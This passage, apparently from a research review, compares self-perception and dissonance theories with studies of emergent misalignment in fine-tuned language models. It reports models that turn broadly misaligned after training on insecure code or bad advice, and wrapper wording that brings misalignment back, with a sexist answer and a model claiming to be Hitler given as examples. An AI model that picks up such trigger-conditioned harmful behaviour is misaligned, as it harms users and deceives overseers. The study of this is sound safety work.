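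The study was small, with about 13 students for each combination of pill and choice. Cooper, Zanna and a colleague later used real drugs and found little attitude change after a mild sedative and more after a mild stimulant, as dissonance theory predicts. Critics objected that people associate pills with bad experiences, which could bias how they interpret their feelings. *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus* (Losch and Cacioppo, 1990) gave participants a different false source for their feelings and concluded that people change their attitudes to reduce the unpleasant feeling rather than the bodily arousal. A more serious problem is that the pill study relies on the effect of choice, which *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) failed to reproduce.

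### A range of attitudes for each theory

The pill study did not settle the matter in favour of dissonance, which would have left Bem's theory with little to explain. *Dissonance and self-perception*, by Fazio, Zanna and Cooper, proposed that self-perception applies when people act close to their existing attitudes, on positions they find acceptable (the latitude of acceptance), and that dissonance applies when they act on positions they find objectionable (the latitude of rejection). For example, someone who mildly favours higher petrol taxes might accept a large increase but reject abolishing the tax.

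They tested this by again giving people something outside themselves to blame for any discomfort. When people had freely committed themselves to a position they rejected, this removed the difference in attitude change between them and people who had little choice. When the position was acceptable, the difference remained. So the attitude change depended on discomfort in the first case but apparently not in the second. This is the best evidence in the dispute that something like Bem's process exists alongside dissonance, because dissonance theory predicts that the false explanation would remove any change that discomfort had caused.

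It is unclear which theory applies to the 1959 experiment under this division, because Festinger and Carlsmith did not measure which positions their students would have accepted. The control group's average rating of −0.45 was close to neutral, so some students may have found it acceptable to call the tasks enjoyable, while others may have considered it plainly false.

Ronis and Greenwald challenged this division in 1979, and Fazio, Zanna and Cooper answered in *On the relationship of data to theory* (1979) that neither theory alone could explain the existing data. A supplement to Greenwald's *Nothing So Theoretical as a Good Method* (2012) still listed the dispute as unresolved. It included a third explanation, impression management, which holds that people report attitudes that will make a good impression. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Methodological Innovation*,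 12 of the 13 long controversies in psychology that Greenwald examined remained unresolved. The pill studies still narrowed the dispute, because anyone who explains attitude change by inference alone has to explain why blaming a pill prevents it.

### Three theories as computer programs

A recent simulation shows that different processes can produce the payment effect. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues used Gemma 2, Google's language model, to play participants in the boring-task experiment. They gave each simulated participant a personality, some childhood memories and a fixed series of questions to work through before acting.

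The questions differed by theory. The Festinger actor listed its attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts with its behaviour and chose a way to resolve any that caused discomfort. The Aronson actor, named after the psychologist Elliot Aronson, did the same only when a conflict threatened its view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem actor asked what kind of person it was, what kind of situation it was in, and what a person like that would do. A fourth actor, the unmodified model, was given no such questions.

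The researchers raised the payments to $5 and $200 and ran each actor 50 times in each condition. The table gives the average enjoyment ratings on the original scale.

| Participant | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Festinger actor | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson actor | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem actor | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
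| Unmodified model | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three theory-based actors enjoyed the task more after the small payment. The Bem actor's results were closest to the students' overall, but that is a poor reason to prefer Bem's theory, because Matyas and colleagues kept adjusting the actors and the simulated laboratory until the known effects appeared.

The researchers adjusted the experiment substantially. At first, many actors did not find the pegs boring because they treated the task as a meditation or a test of concentration, which gave them a reason to enjoy it. The researchers had the experimenter say that the task did not test skill or focus, asked actors only for their next simple action with the pegs, and inserted a memory of finding the work tedious. They needed all three changes. The actors also failed to treat $5 as little and $200 as a lot, and some had a better reason than money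 to lie, because the experimenter seemed stressed and needed help. The researchers therefore repeatedly inserted memories that described the payment as very small or very generous. They also wrote the actor's agreement to lie into its memory, so the actor never made that choice.

The Festinger actor's instructions included a reminder that people usually rationalise what they have done instead of reversing it, which comes close to stating the result. The Bem actor's questions follow Bem's theory only loosely. Bem gave no exact procedure, so the researchers borrowed one from a theory of how people follow social roles, and none of its three questions is directly about what attitude would explain the behaviour. Matyas and colleagues present their models as showing that a mechanism is sufficient, not as precise fits to human data.

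The unmodified Gemma 2 did not reproduce the 1959 result, although its training data very probably included accounts of the experiment. It rated the task slightly higher after the large payment than after the small one, a difference that could easily be chance. Both ratings, given after the model had agreed to call the task enjoyable, were well above its control rating of 0.40. This resembles the first half of Bem's theory, inference from behaviour, without the discounting of behaviour that was well paid. A simpler explanation is that the agreement put the word "enjoyable" into the text from which the model produced its rating.

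The simulation did distinguish Aronson's theory from Festinger's and Bem's on one effect, but it didn't distinguish those two from each other. People's attitudes usually change less if, before the experiment, they write about a value that matters to them. The Aronson actor showed this reduction whatever the value was, while the Festinger and Bem actors showed it only when the value, such as helpfulness, helped to justify the task.

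A simulated pill study would probably distinguish Festinger's theory from Bem's, because only the Festinger actor has a step that registers discomfort. With emergent misalignment, nobody has written the steps in advance, and self-perception and its rivals all explain broad harm, just as Festinger and Bem both explained the payment effect. If researchers could block the conclusion about the assistant's character that self-perception requires, without changing the training answers, harm should decrease if Bem's account is right. The lowered-inhibitions account gives no reason to expect any change.

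## Perceived choice: essay experiments on people and on GPT-4o

If people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, an act they chose freely should change their view of themselves more than one they were ordered to do. Almost anyone might obey an order, so by Kelley's discounting principle, obedience reveals little about character. If emergent misalignment works the same way, training a model on insecure code that the assistant was free not to write should cause more misalignment than training it on the same code written under orders.

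Dissonance theory predicts this too, because someone who had no choice can blame the order and has less conflict to resolve. So an effect of choice cannot distinguish Bem's theory from dissonance theory, but it could still count against some other accounts of emergent misalignment. If the model learns identical answers in both cases, overtraining gives no obvious reason why the amount of freedom in the request should matter. Persona selection could explain the effect, since a character who volunteers bad code is probably worse than one who follows instructions.

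Psychologists usually test the prediction by having people write essays arguing for something they oppose. They stress to only some of the writers that they may decline, then measure everyone's attitudes. A control group writes about an unrelated topic. If people completely discount behaviour they were ordered to perform, those who wrote under orders should end up with the same attitudes as the control group. If people don't discount it at all, the ordered writers should end up with the same attitudes as those who had a choice.

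### Thirty-nine laboratories

Small studies reported effects of choice for decades. *Attitude change and attitude attribution* tested 108 women who were paid to call a dull task interesting. A smaller payment changed their attitudes more when they could refuse, but a larger payment did when they could not. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper reported an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for social psychology, with ten students in each group.

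Vaidis and Sleegers based their replication on that study and recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most laboratories, the students had up to five minutes to write arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees, supposedly for a committee that was considering the increase. In the high-choice group, the experimenter reminded students that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter told them to start. A third group, also given high choice, suggested other topics for future committees.

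The table gives the average ratings. Conflict is rated from 1 to 5 and the other measures from 1 to 9. Higher attitude ratings are more favourable to the policy.

| Group | Felt free to decline | Attitude afterwards | Change in attitude | Felt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High choice, argued for the policy | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Low choice, argued for the policy | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
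| High choice, other topics | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, but it made no difference to their attitudes. The effect of choice on attitude was −0.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Students who argued for the policy ended up more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26). These figures come from the 3,822 students who remained after exclusions, mainly of people who had guessed the purpose or would not be students the following year. Also excluding those who refused to write the essay or ignored the instructions did not change the pattern.

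So people shifted towards what they had written and made no allowance for having been told to write it. Vaidis and Sleegers considered self-perception as an explanation, but thought that the students' discomfort contradicted it. That seems too quick, because Bem's theory neither requires discomfort nor rules it out. The discomfort also did not appear to produce the shift. Among students who argued for the policy under high choice, those who felt more uncomfortable or conflicted were less favourable to it afterwards. The shift could also be self-persuasion, in which people are convinced by arguments they come up with themselves. That would explain why both groups who argued for the policy moved by the same amount, and it does not require them to infer anything about themselves.

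Before the experiment, students rated the policy at about 1.6 out of 9, so most of them firmly rejected it. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper assigned such cases to dissonance theory, so a defender of Bem could object that the replication tested the wrong kind of attitude. But excusing the null result on these grounds also excludes insecure code, the main case that Bem's theory is supposed to explain in language models.

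### Reported freedom is weaker evidence than assigned freedom

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data using students' reports of how free they had felt instead of their experimental group. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom became more favourable towards it. Pauer and colleagues took this as support for the original theory.

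Students who felt free may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their attitudes. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) suggested in their reply to critics, *When Replication Fails*, that students who strongly opposed higher fees may have been harder to move and also felt less free while arguing for them. This could produce the whole result. In an invented example, half the students are strong opponents, who shift by 0.5 points, and half are mild opponents, who shift by 1.5, whether or not they feel free. If 30% of the strong opponents and 70% of the mild ones report feeling free, the average shift is 1.2 points among students who felt free and 0.8 among the rest. Feeling free then appears to add 0.4 points, although it had no effect.

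Random assignment avoids this problem because it puts strong and mild opponents into both groups in roughly equal proportions. Question order is another problem for the reanalysis. Students rated their freedom after reporting their attitude, so those who had become less opposed to the policy might have remembered the request as less of an imposition.

Sleegers and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had preregistered the analysis (specified it before seeing the data). Among students who wrote about other topics, those who reported more freedom tended to change their attitudes *less*. Dissonance theory does not obviously explain this, and Bem's theory does not explain it either.

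A better objection is that the low-choice students still felt they had a good deal of choice. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones observed that their average rating of 4.44 was close to the middle of the scale. Modern consent procedures repeatedly tell volunteers that they may leave, so a laboratory may no longer be able to make them feel compelled. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine published studies had reported even higher perceived choice in their low-choice groups, and that researchers had interpreted those studies as support for dissonance theory. They conceded that the objection justified some scepticism about their result. But if attitude change rises steadily with perceived choice, a two-point difference should have produced some effect. The objection is strongest if people stop changing their attitudes only when perceived choice falls below some low level, and psychologists disagree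 about whether such a threshold exists.

### How observers read an assigned essay

Bem held that people with weak inner cues judge themselves as an observer would, so it matters how observers judge behaviour that somebody ordered. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) reports three experiments in which people read or heard a speech on a controversial topic and estimated the speaker's true attitude. Carleton's *Jones & Harris (1967)* describes a version in which 51 Duke University students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro. The researchers told them that another undergraduate had written it for a writing course, and that either the writer had chosen the side or the instructor had assigned it.

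Readers judged the writer of a pro-Castro essay to be relatively favourable to Castro even when they knew the writer had no choice. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute behaviour to a person's character when the situation explains it. The finding has replicated better than the effect of choice on people's own attitudes. *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2018 replication by Many Labs 2, another large collaboration.

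A defender of Bem could use correspondence bias to explain the null result. If observers infer attitudes from assigned essays, people should do the same with their own, and students ordered to argue for higher fees should change their attitudes as much as those who agreed to. The theory could then explain an effect of choice by discounting and the lack of one by correspondence bias.

Jones and Harris's other results make this harder to argue. They predicted that choice would matter more when the person was unlikely to take the position, and this held with varying strength in all three experiments. Hearing that an American student chose to write for Castro is much more informative than hearing that one chose to write against him, because readers already expect American students to oppose him. Students rarely want higher tuition fees, so choice should have made a clear difference in the replication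 too. Observers discount unchosen behaviour too little, but they do discount it, and a difference of −0.03 requires people not to discount their own unchosen behaviour at all.

That assumption would also undermine the self-perception account of language models. Discounting is how the account explains why a model stayed well behaved after training on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose. Without discounting, requested and unrequested code should do equal damage. The defender could plausibly say that a good reason excuses behaviour better than a bare order does, but then the prediction would be about justification rather than choice.

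### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) reports the clearest effect of choice in a language model. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, including the Harvard psychologist Mahzarin Banaji, asked GPT-4o for an essay of about 600 words that presented Vladimir Putin as a good or a bad leader. Then, in what they described as an unrelated task, they had the model rate Putin on seven-point scales for his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to give its "true perceptions" and not to base its answers on the essay.

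In the first study, every request for a Putin essay told GPT-4o that it could choose freely whether to write a positive or a negative one, but that the researchers needed more of one kind. In control conversations, the model wrote about the normal distribution. GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after a positive essay than after a negative one, with the control ratings in between. The second study added a no-choice version of all three requests, making six conditions of 150 conversations each. The table gives the average of the four ratings, rescaled so that the overall average is zero and the standard deviation is one.

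| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Normal distribution | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Negative about Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 without choice and 2.32 with it (Cohen's d of 3.23 and 4.18), so the gap without choice was about three quarters as large as the gap with it. Measured against the matching control, choice strengthened the effects of positive and negative essays by similar amounts, about 0.29 and 0.27. The ratings themselves changed mainly after positive essays because choice also slightly raised ratings after the control essay.

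Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by human standards. That is true when they are measured by Cohen's d, but the comparison is somewhat misleading because d divides by the spread within each group, and repeated runs of one model probably vary less than different people do. The difference in ratings is easier to interpret. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing a positive essay than after choosing a negative one, and his impact on Russia two points higher. The researchers confirmed the result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

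The influence of earlier text on later text can explain most of the shift, as Lehr and colleagues also consider. A model produces each word from the text already in its context window, the stretch of conversation it can take into account, so praise for Putin there makes further praise more likely. They argue that this cannot explain the extra effect of choice, because an essay should have the same influence whether or not the model was given a choice. To check whether GPT-4o had written better essays when given a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the result.

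However, the request was also in the context window, and its two versions differed in more than the amount of choice. The choice version said that the researchers already had essays on one side and asked for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader". The no-choice version didn't mention the existing essays, asked for one side only and ended with "I insist". Any of these differences could have affected the later ratings. GPT-4o might have taken the insistence as a sign that the essay expressed the user's wishes and carried less information about Putin. A cleaner test would mention the existing essays and ask for the same side in both versions, and change only whether the model may decline.

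GPT-4o also fits the textbook account of human behaviour better than the students in the 39 laboratories did. The researchers took the wording of their choice instruction from dissonance experiments, and the model's training text very probably included many descriptions of such experiments and their supposed results. GPT-4o may have reproduced what psychologists had written about people, though exposure to the literature does not guarantee this. Without extra instructions, Gemma 2 did not reproduce the famous effect of payment in the simulation by Matyas and colleagues. But if GPT-4o did imitate the literature, its sensitivity to choice would be poor evidence that it inferred an attitude from its own behaviour.

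### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Self-perception requires the behaviour to be one's own. If a model's opinion of Putin shifts as much after reading somebody else's essay as after writing its own, self-perception isn't needed to explain the shift.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first Putin study three times and varied whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user pasted it into a message. They ran the test in the chat interface, through OpenAI's API, and with the whole exchange in a single block of text that named either the user or the model as the author. In every version, GPT-4o's ratings shifted toward the essay's position. Cummins and colleagues concluded that the model was responding to its context in general and that the results could be explained without assuming it has a self.

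This is a good objection to the first study, where any favourable text could have produced the effect. It is weaker against the second, because Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the choice manipulation. They note that small changes in wording often alter a model's output in unexpected ways, which could explain the effect of choice, but they did not test whether it does. Their argument also relies on the shift appearing whoever wrote the essay, whereas self-perception theory predicts a *larger* shift when the model wrote it. Favourable text could move the ratings in both cases, and authorship could still increase the shift.

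In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues said that new data invalidated the evidence against their original findings. They also rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person, since they had described its behaviour as mimicry and denied that it showed sentience.

Authorship makes a difference in at least one other task. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) examined how often a model changes its answer when it gets a second chance. The model tended to keep its first answer when that answer was visible. This tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It then changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see the first answer and 31.3% when it could not, a difference that could easily be chance. So a model can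 treat the same kind of text differently depending on who it is told wrote it, contrary to what Cummins and colleagues suggest. But keeping an answer is very different from forming a view of one's own character, and a model might simply have learned that people stand by what they have said.

Varying authorship and choice together would be more informative than varying either alone. If GPT-4o infers its attitude from its own conduct, offering it a choice should increase the shift in its attitude when it wrote the essay, and do little when someone else wrote it. If the offer increases the shift equally in both cases, the wording of the request is the more likely cause.

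### From one conversation to training

Even a clean effect of choice on GPT-4o's ratings would not show that choice matters in emergent misalignment. The Putin essay was still in the conversation when the model answered the questions, and the model's weights did not change. Nothing in the experiment suggests that GPT-4o's opinion of Putin would still be different in a new conversation without the essay.

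After fine-tuning, by contrast, the insecure code is absent when a user asks the misaligned model how to relieve boredom, so whatever the model learned from it has to be in the weights. Each training step makes an answer more likely after its request, and usually changes the model little if the request already made that answer likely. An order to write insecure code could therefore reduce what the model learns simply by making the code more likely beforehand. That would look like discounting, but it would not require the model to draw any conclusion about itself.

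There is some evidence that beliefs about the self can be trained into a model's weights. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports experiments on ten open-weight models. Some versions were trained on reactions written as if by someone who believed they were incapable, and others on reactions that expressed the opposite belief. The first group answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often to factual questions they had previously answered correctly. The change remained when the researchers gave the models another role. This makes the self-perception account more plausible as a description of training, but the models learned from reactions that already expressed a belief and did not have to infer one from their own behavior. The experiments also did not vary choice.

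Nobody appears to have published a fine-tuning study that varies choice alone. The closest work uses inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction requesting or permitting the bad behaviour to the training prompts and removes that instruction at test time. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) compared many such instructions, but an instruction to misbehave differs from an ordinary request in both what it asks for and how much freedom it leaves the model.

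The wording of these instructions can matter a great deal. In one set of experiments in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained without an added instruction gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. The rate was 6% when the training instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and 2% when it was to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century figure might. Neither instruction offered the model a choice, so if one request that gave the model a choice and one that ordered it to comply produced rates several percentage points apart, that would not be enough to show that choice had an effect. Researchers would need to test several wordings of each kind of request, all paired with the same answers.

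## Harmful intent: insecure code written for a security class

Researchers have varied the apparent intent behind training answers more often than the freedom to refuse. The first such test was the educational control in the original insecure-code experiment. Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's flawed answers and changed only the users' messages, so that each user asked for vulnerable code and gave a legitimate reason. The requests and reasons varied. One user teaches a secure coding course and needs bad examples for students.

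GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on the original set, but showed no broad misalignment after training on the educational set. For GPT-4.1, the rates were about 50% and almost zero, respectively.

Both sets contain the same code, so the code alone cannot explain the difference. One of the *Nature* referees asked whether sinister words in the code, such as "kill", "exploit" and "payload", might explain the result. Betley and colleagues replied in the *Peer Review File* that "kill" and "exploit" never appear in the 6,000 examples and that "payload" appears five times. Any effect of such words should also have appeared after training on the educational set.

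### Three changes in one prompt

The teacher asks for insecure code, so the assistant no longer adds the flaw on its own initiative. The request also justifies the flaw, because students need bad examples to learn from. And it removes the sign of malice, since the teacher knows about the flaw and wants it there, whereas in the original dataset the assistant slips it into code for a user who wanted code that works. Any of these changes could have kept the model well behaved, and the control cannot show which one did.

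Other cases would separate the user's request, the good reason for it, and deception by the assistant. A user could ask for vulnerable code without giving a reason. A user could also ask for it to break into an employer's network, which is a bad purpose, but the assistant would hide nothing from that user. If an assistant wrote flawed code unasked and then pointed out the flaw, it would have no request or good reason, but it would not be deceiving anyone.

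Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests also did not become broadly misaligned, even though the assistant in their training examples did bad things on request without a good reason. A legitimate purpose may be unnecessary for avoiding broad misalignment. It may be enough that the user asked, or that the assistant did not deceive the user. This evidence is weaker than the educational control because the training answers differed as well as the requests.

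### Benign words instead of an inferred motive

The second *Nature* referee suspected that the model was responding to benign words around the code instead of perceiving a deceptive motive when those words are missing. The referee wrote that educational prompts might act as "strong contextual anchors" that override the spread of bad behaviour.

Betley and colleagues replied that bad advice in medicine, finance and other fields also causes emergent misalignment, and that subtle errors cause slightly more of it than obvious ones. They added that other researchers had found features inside misaligned models that correspond to a toxic persona. But none of those experiments varied the benign words, so the reply does not really answer the objection.

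The objection is also ambiguous. If benign words keep the model behaving well, adding them to a test question should make a harmful answer less likely. But the model might instead learn to behave badly only where those words appear, and then adding them should make a harmful answer more likely.

### Harm that returns with the classroom wording

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the unmodified educational set in seven runs. They asked the eight questions both alone and inside a wrapper that resembled the training requests. In the wrapper, the user is preparing materials for a class, and the text ends with a note that the answer will not intentionally contain errors and is for legitimate purposes only.

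The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the wrapper, an average of 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, and the rate was much higher on some questions. When asked about women and men, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the wrapper.

The benign words made the model behave worse. This counts against the idea that such words keep its behaviour good, and fits the idea that the model had come to associate its bad behaviour with them.

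However, GPT-4o barely showed the effect. After the same training, it gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time inside the wrapper and 0.4% inside a web-programming template. The comparison with secure code is also incomplete, because the training data for the secure-code models contained no classroom wording. Training a model on secure code requested for a class would test whether the effect depends on the code being insecure.

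Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in training sets that mixed good and bad answers. In one, 20% of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. In another, 20% of the examples were insecure code, and the rest were helpful chat. The table compares the rates of misaligned answers for these sets with those for the original insecure-code set.

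| Training set | Model | Plain questions | Questions resembling the bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 8.7% (bored on a fishing trip) |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |

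The fish figure is for a single question. Two other questions, one about making money in the maritime industry and one about choosing guests for a seafood dinner, gave rates of 4.3% and 1.4%. In the chat mixtures, the rate on plain questions stayed below the limits in the table even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. Further training on good answers helped more. After GPT-4o had been trained on insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful chat lowered its rate to 0.41% on questions with a coding cue and to about 0.1% on questions without one.

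### What a defender of the theory could add

Discounting alone does not predict the 7.1%. If a class's need for bad examples explains the code, the code is weak evidence of the assistant's character, and a classroom prompt should have no bad character to bring out. That need does not explain the answers given under the classroom prompt either, because nobody asked for anything sexist or dangerous.

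A defender could say that the model only partly discounts the insecure code when there is a good reason for it, as people do when they infer a writer's views from an essay they know was assigned. The model would then infer a slightly worse character for the assistant, which should also show on questions without classroom wording. Coding cues roughly tripled the misalignment rate for GPT-4o trained on insecure code, from 20% to 65%. If classroom wording had a similar effect, a rate of 7.1% with it would correspond to about 2% without it, but the observed rate without it was close to zero. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from one model and prompt to another.

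The defender might also say that the model treats the excuse as false. People with bad intentions often claim legitimate purposes, and an assistant that accepts such claims thousands of times may look like an accomplice. That could explain why the phrase triggers harmful answers, but again it does not explain why questions without the phrase get safe ones.

A better addition comes from Kelley's covariation model, in which people sometimes attribute behaviour to the combination of a person and a circumstance. A language model might similarly learn that the assistant is bad *when dealing with classes*. Together with incomplete discounting, this fits the results for GPT-4.1. In the fish recipes, the assistant poisons fish dishes and no others, which provides the information about distinctiveness that the original insecure-code examples lacked. Kelley's model then implies that the bad character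 should remain tied to fish, and it did, although it spread to topics as far from cooking as making money.

The account based on distance from the training data predicts the same containment without any inference about character. Two results favour it, because the models seem to have responded largely to the wording of a request, whereas discounting depends on its meaning. The wrapper still brought out misalignment even though it ruled out the intentional errors that users had asked for in training. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. At test time, an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led some of these models to identify themselves as Hitler.

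But resemblance to the training prompts does not explain the original contrast. Every example in the insecure set also contained a distinctive cue, a request for code, so the model could have learned to misbehave only on coding requests. Instead, it became misaligned on plain questions too. A cue-based explanation therefore has to show why mentioning a class limits the misalignment so much better than requesting code does. Discounting is one possible reason. A simpler one is that the model has less to learn from an example when the user has already requested flawed code.

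According to Dubiński and colleagues, training can teach the model the flawed answers by changing its overall tendencies or its tendencies in particular contexts, and remedies such as mixing in good data mainly remove the overall change. This account describes the pattern well, but it does not explain why one kind of request leads mostly to contextual change and another leads to both.

The same paper tests whether it matters whose behaviour the model learns from. GPT-4.1 learned to answer trivia questions wrongly, under an instruction to do so, from either its own answers or those of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. With the instruction repeated at test time, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. A theory about learning from one's own behaviour might suggest that the model's own answers would cause more misalignment. A defender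 of the theory can reply that both datasets present the answers as the assistant's, and that training on a model's own answers changes it less because it was already likely to give them.

### Whether more visible intent does more damage

If perceived intent matters, training sets that show bad intent more plainly should cause more misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on OpenAI's experiment with car maintenance advice, compared two kinds of wrong answer. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and write three answers to each question: one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail.

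Both kinds of error made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and subtle errors did so slightly more on average. This could support the intent account, because an error that is hard to notice looks like an attempt to deceive, while an absurd one looks like a joke. However, a defender of that account could have explained the opposite result just as easily, because a subtle error may be an honest mistake, whereas advice to avoid all doctors must be deliberate. Unless researchers first ask people how malicious each kind of answer seems, the comparison is weak evidence about intent.

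The scoring may also have hidden some of the misalignment in models trained on obvious errors. Wang and colleagues counted satirical or absurd answers as incoherent and replaced them with new ones, and these models gave more such answers. The difference is small enough that this could explain all of it.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made intent far more visible. They instructed a model to be evil and had it answer users' questions about health, careers and car maintenance from Wang and colleagues. They trained two fairly small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on these answers, and trained other copies on the wrong advice from Wang and colleagues. The evil answers caused much more misalignment than the wrong advice, which caused almost none. Only the wrong advice lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so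 damage to the models' abilities is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

This is the clearest sign that a display of bad character matters more than bad content, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, an evil answer differs from a merely wrong one in tone, content and purpose, and it may not be very surprising that a model trained to sound evil about cars also sounds evil about careers. Second, the near-zero result for wrong advice is odd and may reflect an unusually weak baseline. Wang and colleagues found substantial misalignment in GPT-4o after training on such advice, and Betley and colleagues told the *Nature* referees that other researchers had misaligned Llama-3.1-8B itself with bad advice.

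Su and colleagues also trained models on sycophantic answers, which agree with the user too readily, and on answers that confidently make things up. Both traits spread to new subjects more strongly than evil did. Self-perception theory can explain this, since Bem meant it to cover all kinds of attitudes, but persona selection can explain it too.

A cleaner test would keep the answers the same and change only the stated motive. Dubiński and colleagues came close to this when they trained the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B. One version of the data included Qwen's reasoning before each answer, which could contain a harmless explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer. The other left the reasoning out. When the training instruction was repeated at test time, the model trained with the reasoning gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared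 with 6.3% for the model trained without it.

A visible harmless motive therefore seems to have halved the harm. But a similar set of wrong answers, which Qwen wrote without any reasoning, led to a rate of 18.4%. Most of the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% therefore occurred without a stated motive in the data, perhaps because of the remaining empty reasoning markers or because the answers were different.

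Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, paired chemistry questions from an archive of online question-and-answer sites with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human-written answer. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. This further complicates the explanation based on harmful intent, because people who write bad chemistry answers are presumably confused more often than malicious, and the most upvoted answers should show no bad intent.

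Zhang and colleagues give no separate rates for the two sets in their main results, so the size of the difference is unclear. One of their two main scores, alignment with human values, also falls when an answer is incoherent, so part of the change could be a loss of quality. Wang and colleagues found that training on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Both results suggest that ordinary damage from fine-tuning accounts for some of the measured misalignment, and a theory about inferred character does not need to explain that part.

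### Odd or crude answers that harm nobody

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions about taste. The assistant's answers named unpopular things, such as unpopular music and buildings. The trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time. None of the training answers harmed or deceived anyone, and neither the instructions for writing them nor the model that wrote them was misaligned.

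The experiment had fairly good controls. In a matched training set, the assistant expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and with the same force, and this set caused notably less misalignment. Other sets varied the length of the answers and the strength of the opinions, and unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B. Woodruff had chosen the tastes because models misaligned by other training tended to express them, so those models already had a link between these tastes and a bad character. The misalignment rate is about a third of the roughly 50% that insecure code produced in GPT-4.1, but the two training sets differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of harmful intent.

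In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) ran a much smaller experiment, training GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 200 questions with correct, harmless answers about excrement. One answer, for example, suggested that a farmer spread manure to improve crop yields. Bostock then sampled 200 answers to each of the eight questions. Most were fine, but a few were harmful in ways unrelated to excrement, such as expressing a wish to break into government computers or suggesting that the user combine cleaning products.

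A control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions produced fewer harmful answers. Owain Evans, a researcher on the original insecure-code study, commented that fine-tuning on benign data can cause 1–2% misalignment on these questions, so a few bad answers would not be remarkable without that control. But the crude answers required a much larger change in the model than the ordinary ones did. Training loss, which measures how unexpected the answers are to the model, started at about 6 nats for the crude answers and 3 for the ordinary ones, which corresponds to typical probabilities of about 0.25% and 5% per token (a word or part of a word). Both losses ended near 1.

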